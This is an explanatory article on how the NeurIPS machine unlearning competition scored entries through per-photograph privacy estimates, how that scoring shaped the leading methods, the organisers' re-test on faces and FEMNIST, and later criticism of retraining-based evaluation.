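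Unlearning is unnecessary if the original model was trained with enough differential privacy to cover a group as large as the forget set. That model already meets the definition of unlearning, so the unlearning algorithm can return it unchanged, but training this way reduces accuracy.

### From a photograph to a score

The scoring system handled each photograph in the forget set separately because some are harder to forget than others. It ran all 1,024 models on each photograph and recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group. It then rescaled each confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9.

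Next, the evaluation tried many simple rules for separating unlearned models from retrained ones. Some used a single threshold and assigned every model above it to the group with the higher median. Others used two thresholds and assigned every model between them to the group with the more sharply peaked values. Two thresholds are needed because unlearned models sometimes cluster in the middle of the retrained models' range, where no single threshold separates them well. The organisers stopped at two because more complex rules might pick up chance patterns in the 1,024 values.

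Each rule had its own error rates and so its own ε, and the system assigned the photograph the largest ε. If a rule separated the groups perfectly, its ε was infinite. If exactly one of a rule's error rates was zero, the system discarded the rule, assuming that the zero resulted from having too few models.

The photograph then earned points according to a table in the evaluation document of the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition:

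| ε | Points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.125 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.0625 |

The points go on halving in this way up to an ε of 6.5, which is beyond anything that an imperfect rule can produce with 512 models per group. (The formula printed in the 2024 report would give 2 points in the best band, which seems to be a slip.)

Suppose the best rule has an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20, and δ is close to zero. The first logarithm is log(0.90/0.20), or about 1.50, and the second is log(0.80/0.10), or about 2.08. ε is the larger of the two, 2.08, so the photograph scores 0.0625 points.

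The average over all the photographs in the forget set is the forgetting quality, F. The final score adjusts it for utility:

final score = F × (retain accuracy, unlearned ÷ retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned ÷ retrained).

If F is 0.10 and the unlearned models reach 95% accuracy on the retain set and 92% on the test set, while the retrained models reach 99% and 96%, the final score is about 0.092. Moderate losses of accuracy therefore have little effect on the score compared with differences in F.

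### What a score near 0.1 means

Leading entries scored around 0.1 on a scale that runs to 1. Ahn and colleagues, who competed as team Forget, averaged about 0.09, roughly double the fine-tuning baseline.

If every photograph had the same ε, a score of 0.1 would correspond to an ε of about 2. An auditor who made both kinds of error equally often would then correctly tell an unlearned model from a retrained one about 88% of the time. By this measure, even the best entries produced models that were far from indistinguishable from retrained ones.

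But an algorithm could also average 0.1 by forgetting a tenth of the photographs almost perfectly and leaving the rest fully exposed. The halving favours such uneven results. Lowering one photograph's ε from 0.6 to 0.4 adds half a point, whereas lowering another's from 6 to 2.1 adds only about 0.06, although the second change protects the person in the picture far more. The organisers had considered scoring each entry by its worst photograph, but worried that this would be too pessimistic and would make most algorithms look alike.

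A perfect score was probably out of reach, even for retraining. The system picks the best of many rules after seeing the data, so it will find some differences that are due only to chance. Suppose a rule picks out four of the 512 models in one group and one of the 512 in the other. With δ near zero, that gives an ε of log 4, or about 1.39, and the photograph earns 0.25 points. The natural baseline would be a second batch of retrained models, which would almost certainly score below 1, so a score of 0.1 is somewhat better than it looks.

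### How the score shaped the entries

Because the score compared groups of models, an algorithm needed the right amount of variety across its runs as well as good individual results. When Ahn and colleagues reset the layers that mattered most to the model's predictions, as measured by Fisher information, they scored 0.0486, slightly below the 0.0496 they got from fine-tuning alone. Resetting randomly chosen layers scored 0.0617. They attribute the first method's lower score to its choosing the same layers in every run, which made the 512 models too similar. This is plausible, though the two methods also reset different layers, which could account for some of the gap.

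They also tried randomly cropping the photographs during training, a common way to make image classifiers more robust, and the score fell to 0.00001. The retrained models had trained on uncropped photographs, so models trained on cropped ones probably had different confidence levels. An algorithm could lose nearly all its points for such a difference, even if it had nothing to do with the deleted faces.

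Mixing two methods, as toshi_k and MarvelWorld did, is another way to add variety. On the public leaderboard, each of their methods alone scored between 0.070 and 0.072, according to the slides by Triantafillou and colleagues. On the private leaderboard, their mixture scored 0.0785, and 0.0756 with the two methods' shares reversed. It is unclear whether mixing helped, because the two leaderboards used different splits of the data. It could plausibly improve the score, though, since two groups of models that each miss part of the retrained models' range may cover it better together. The definition also permits mixing, since it allows an algorithm to choose its method at random.

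Five of the top eight entries (third, fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth place) never used the forget set. They damaged the original model without regard to whose faces it should forget, then trained it again on the retain set. This is closer to retraining with less compute than to targeted removal. The definition allows it because the result only has to resemble a retrained model. But the approach works only if the company still has the rest of the training data and enough compute for several passes over it.

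### The organisers' re-test

In their 2024 report, Triantafillou and colleagues re-tested seven of the top eight entries on the contest's face data with a fresh forget set, using 1,024 models per group and repeating the comparison. They also tested the fine-tuning baseline and five published methods. NegGrad+ and SCRUB push the model away from its answers on the forget set while training it on the retain set. Random Label trains the model on random answers for the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the most relevant weights. L1 Sparse fine-tunes the model while pushing its weights towards zero.

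Several contest entries beat the published methods on both F and the final score. Sebastian Oleszko's entry had the highest F but lost the most to the accuracy adjustment, presumably because it reset 99% of the model's parameters. Team Forget's was the other top entry on F. These two had finished fourth and eighth in the contest, so contest rank doesn't reliably show which algorithm forgets best.

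Some photographs were hard to forget for all twelve methods, with ε near the maximum every time. For others, the difficulty depended on the method, and the photographs that were hardest for Oleszko's entry were often not the hardest for team Forget's. Unlike other top entries, team Forget's left very few photographs with an ε above 4. A company that cares about its most exposed customers might therefore prefer it, even to an algorithm with a better average.

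The organisers also checked whether a cheaper comparison would have given the same ranking. The differences in cost are large, as these figures for 20 repeats with 1,024 models per group show:

| Set-up | Original models trained | Retrained models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Full: new models for every repeat | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping: repeated draws from a pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N: one set of each, reused | 1,024 | 1,024 |
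| Reuse-N-1: a single original model | 1 | 1,024 |

At about five minutes per model, the full version would take one GPU around 140 days before any unlearning began. The contest used the version that needed the least compute, with 512 retrained models and no repeats.

The first three set-ups gave similar values of F and the same ranking. The ranking also stayed the same when the organisers chose the rules on one batch of models and measured their error rates on another, although F rose slightly. This suggests that the original method had fitted some chance patterns, but not enough to favour one algorithm over another.

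The contest's own set-up was the exception, because it underrated fanchuan's winning entry. That algorithm adds no random noise, so its runs differ less from one another than those of the other entries. If they all start from the same original model, they may end up too similar to match the spread of the retrained models. Starting from many different originals makes them vary more. This affects how to interpret team Forget's discovery, since some of the randomness that entrants added may have made up for the contest's shortcut of using a single original model.

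Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found a similar problem with other algorithms. In their image tests, they trained 75 original models and ran each unlearning method ten times on each. For most methods, the results varied more between original models than between runs on the same model. Repeating the unlearning on one original model cannot average out the variation between models. They say the organisers' experiments also relied on a single original model, which is true of the contest but not of the main re-test.

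Triantafillou and colleagues also tested the entries on another dataset, FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from many writers, and had the models forget some of the writers. They ran each method with its old settings, and then again after light tuning. Some entries beat the published methods and others did not, while Random Label outperformed several entries after tuning. Oleszko's entry was by far the best with its old settings. The organisers found no good settings for fanchuan's entry among those they tried. More extensive tuning might have changed the order, so this was mainly a test of how easily each method could be reused.

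### Criticism and later work

The comparison with published methods was not entirely fair, because only the entrants had developed their code against this score. To compensate, the organisers tuned the published methods on the same score. But they tried at most 27 combinations of settings for each method, far less than the combined effort of more than a thousand teams.

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on more equal terms. It tested 18 methods, including seven leading contest entries, on five image datasets and two types of network. It tried 300 combinations of settings for every method and did not use the contest's score. The Kookmin University team's second-placed method was consistently among the best, and toshi_k's half of the fifth-placed entry also did well. The winner's method was less reliable across datasets and networks. So at least some of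 the progress seems real, though the leaderboard may not have ranked the methods in the right order.

Cadet and colleagues also found plain fine-tuning to be a reliable baseline, but it had the lowest F in the organisers' re-test. The choice of forget set may explain much of this difference. Cadet and colleagues removed 10% of the images at random, while the contest removed all the images of particular people, which leaves more for the algorithm to undo.

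According to the slides, Seif Eddine Achour, who came third, argued that the retrained model "is not always the ideal one" and that similarity to it is a poor measure of how well a model has unlearned. In one of his experiments, a 1% loss of accuracy on the retain set brought a 24% loss on the forget set, which he evidently regarded as a good result. That view is mistaken for deletion requests, because unusually poor answers on the forgotten faces could reveal whose photographs had been removed. His argument is stronger when the aim is to remove mislabelled or manipulated data, and the organisers accept that such uses may need other measures.

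*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* makes a more basic objection, that closeness to a retrained model is the wrong definition of unlearning because different datasets can produce the same model. A model's weights therefore cannot prove which data it was trained on. This is a serious problem for a regulator who receives only a finished model from a company. It matters less for the contest, where the organisers ran each algorithm themselves and compared many results.

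Even if the retrained model is the right standard, there are many ways to measure closeness to it. Georgiev, Park and colleagues also compare outputs with those of retrained models, but call the choice of distance "both very important and quite subtle" and propose their own. The contest used only one number per photograph, the model's confidence in the correct answer, so a model could match the retrained ones on that number and still differ elsewhere. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports a similar problem with a related measure for language models. One unlearned model could still reproduce the answers it was supposed to have forgotten, but it scored −5.03 when the test used paraphrased answers and −31.05 with the original wording (higher is better).

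The hardest problem to get around is that scoring a single algorithm this way requires hundreds of retrained models, when unlearning is meant to avoid retraining even one. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that a practical measure must do without the retrained model, because nobody has one in real use. Triantafillou and colleagues agree that checking every deletion this way would defeat the purpose, but suggest that a company could test an algorithm thoroughly once and then rely on it for later requests. That requires good evidence that the algorithm also works on new data and new forget sets, which the FEMNIST results do not provide for most entries.

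Later researchers have reduced the computation needed by using far fewer models. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, adapted the official scoring code to test whether an algorithm can skip images in the forget set that had little influence on the model. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because the contest's face data was no longer available free of charge. With 20 models per group, the winner's method had an F of 0.019 on CIFAR-10 when it processed the whole forget set and 0.021 when it skipped many of the low-influence images. They conclude that the measure shows no discernible difference.

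With so few models, however, it could hardly have shown one. The lowest error rate above zero is one in 20, so no imperfect rule can give an ε above about 2.9, and an ε of 2.9 is worth 0.03 points. If Kleiman and colleagues kept the contest's points table, an average of 0.02 means that some rule separated the two groups perfectly for many of the images. The scores were already close to the bottom of the scale, so worse forgetting could not have lowered them much.
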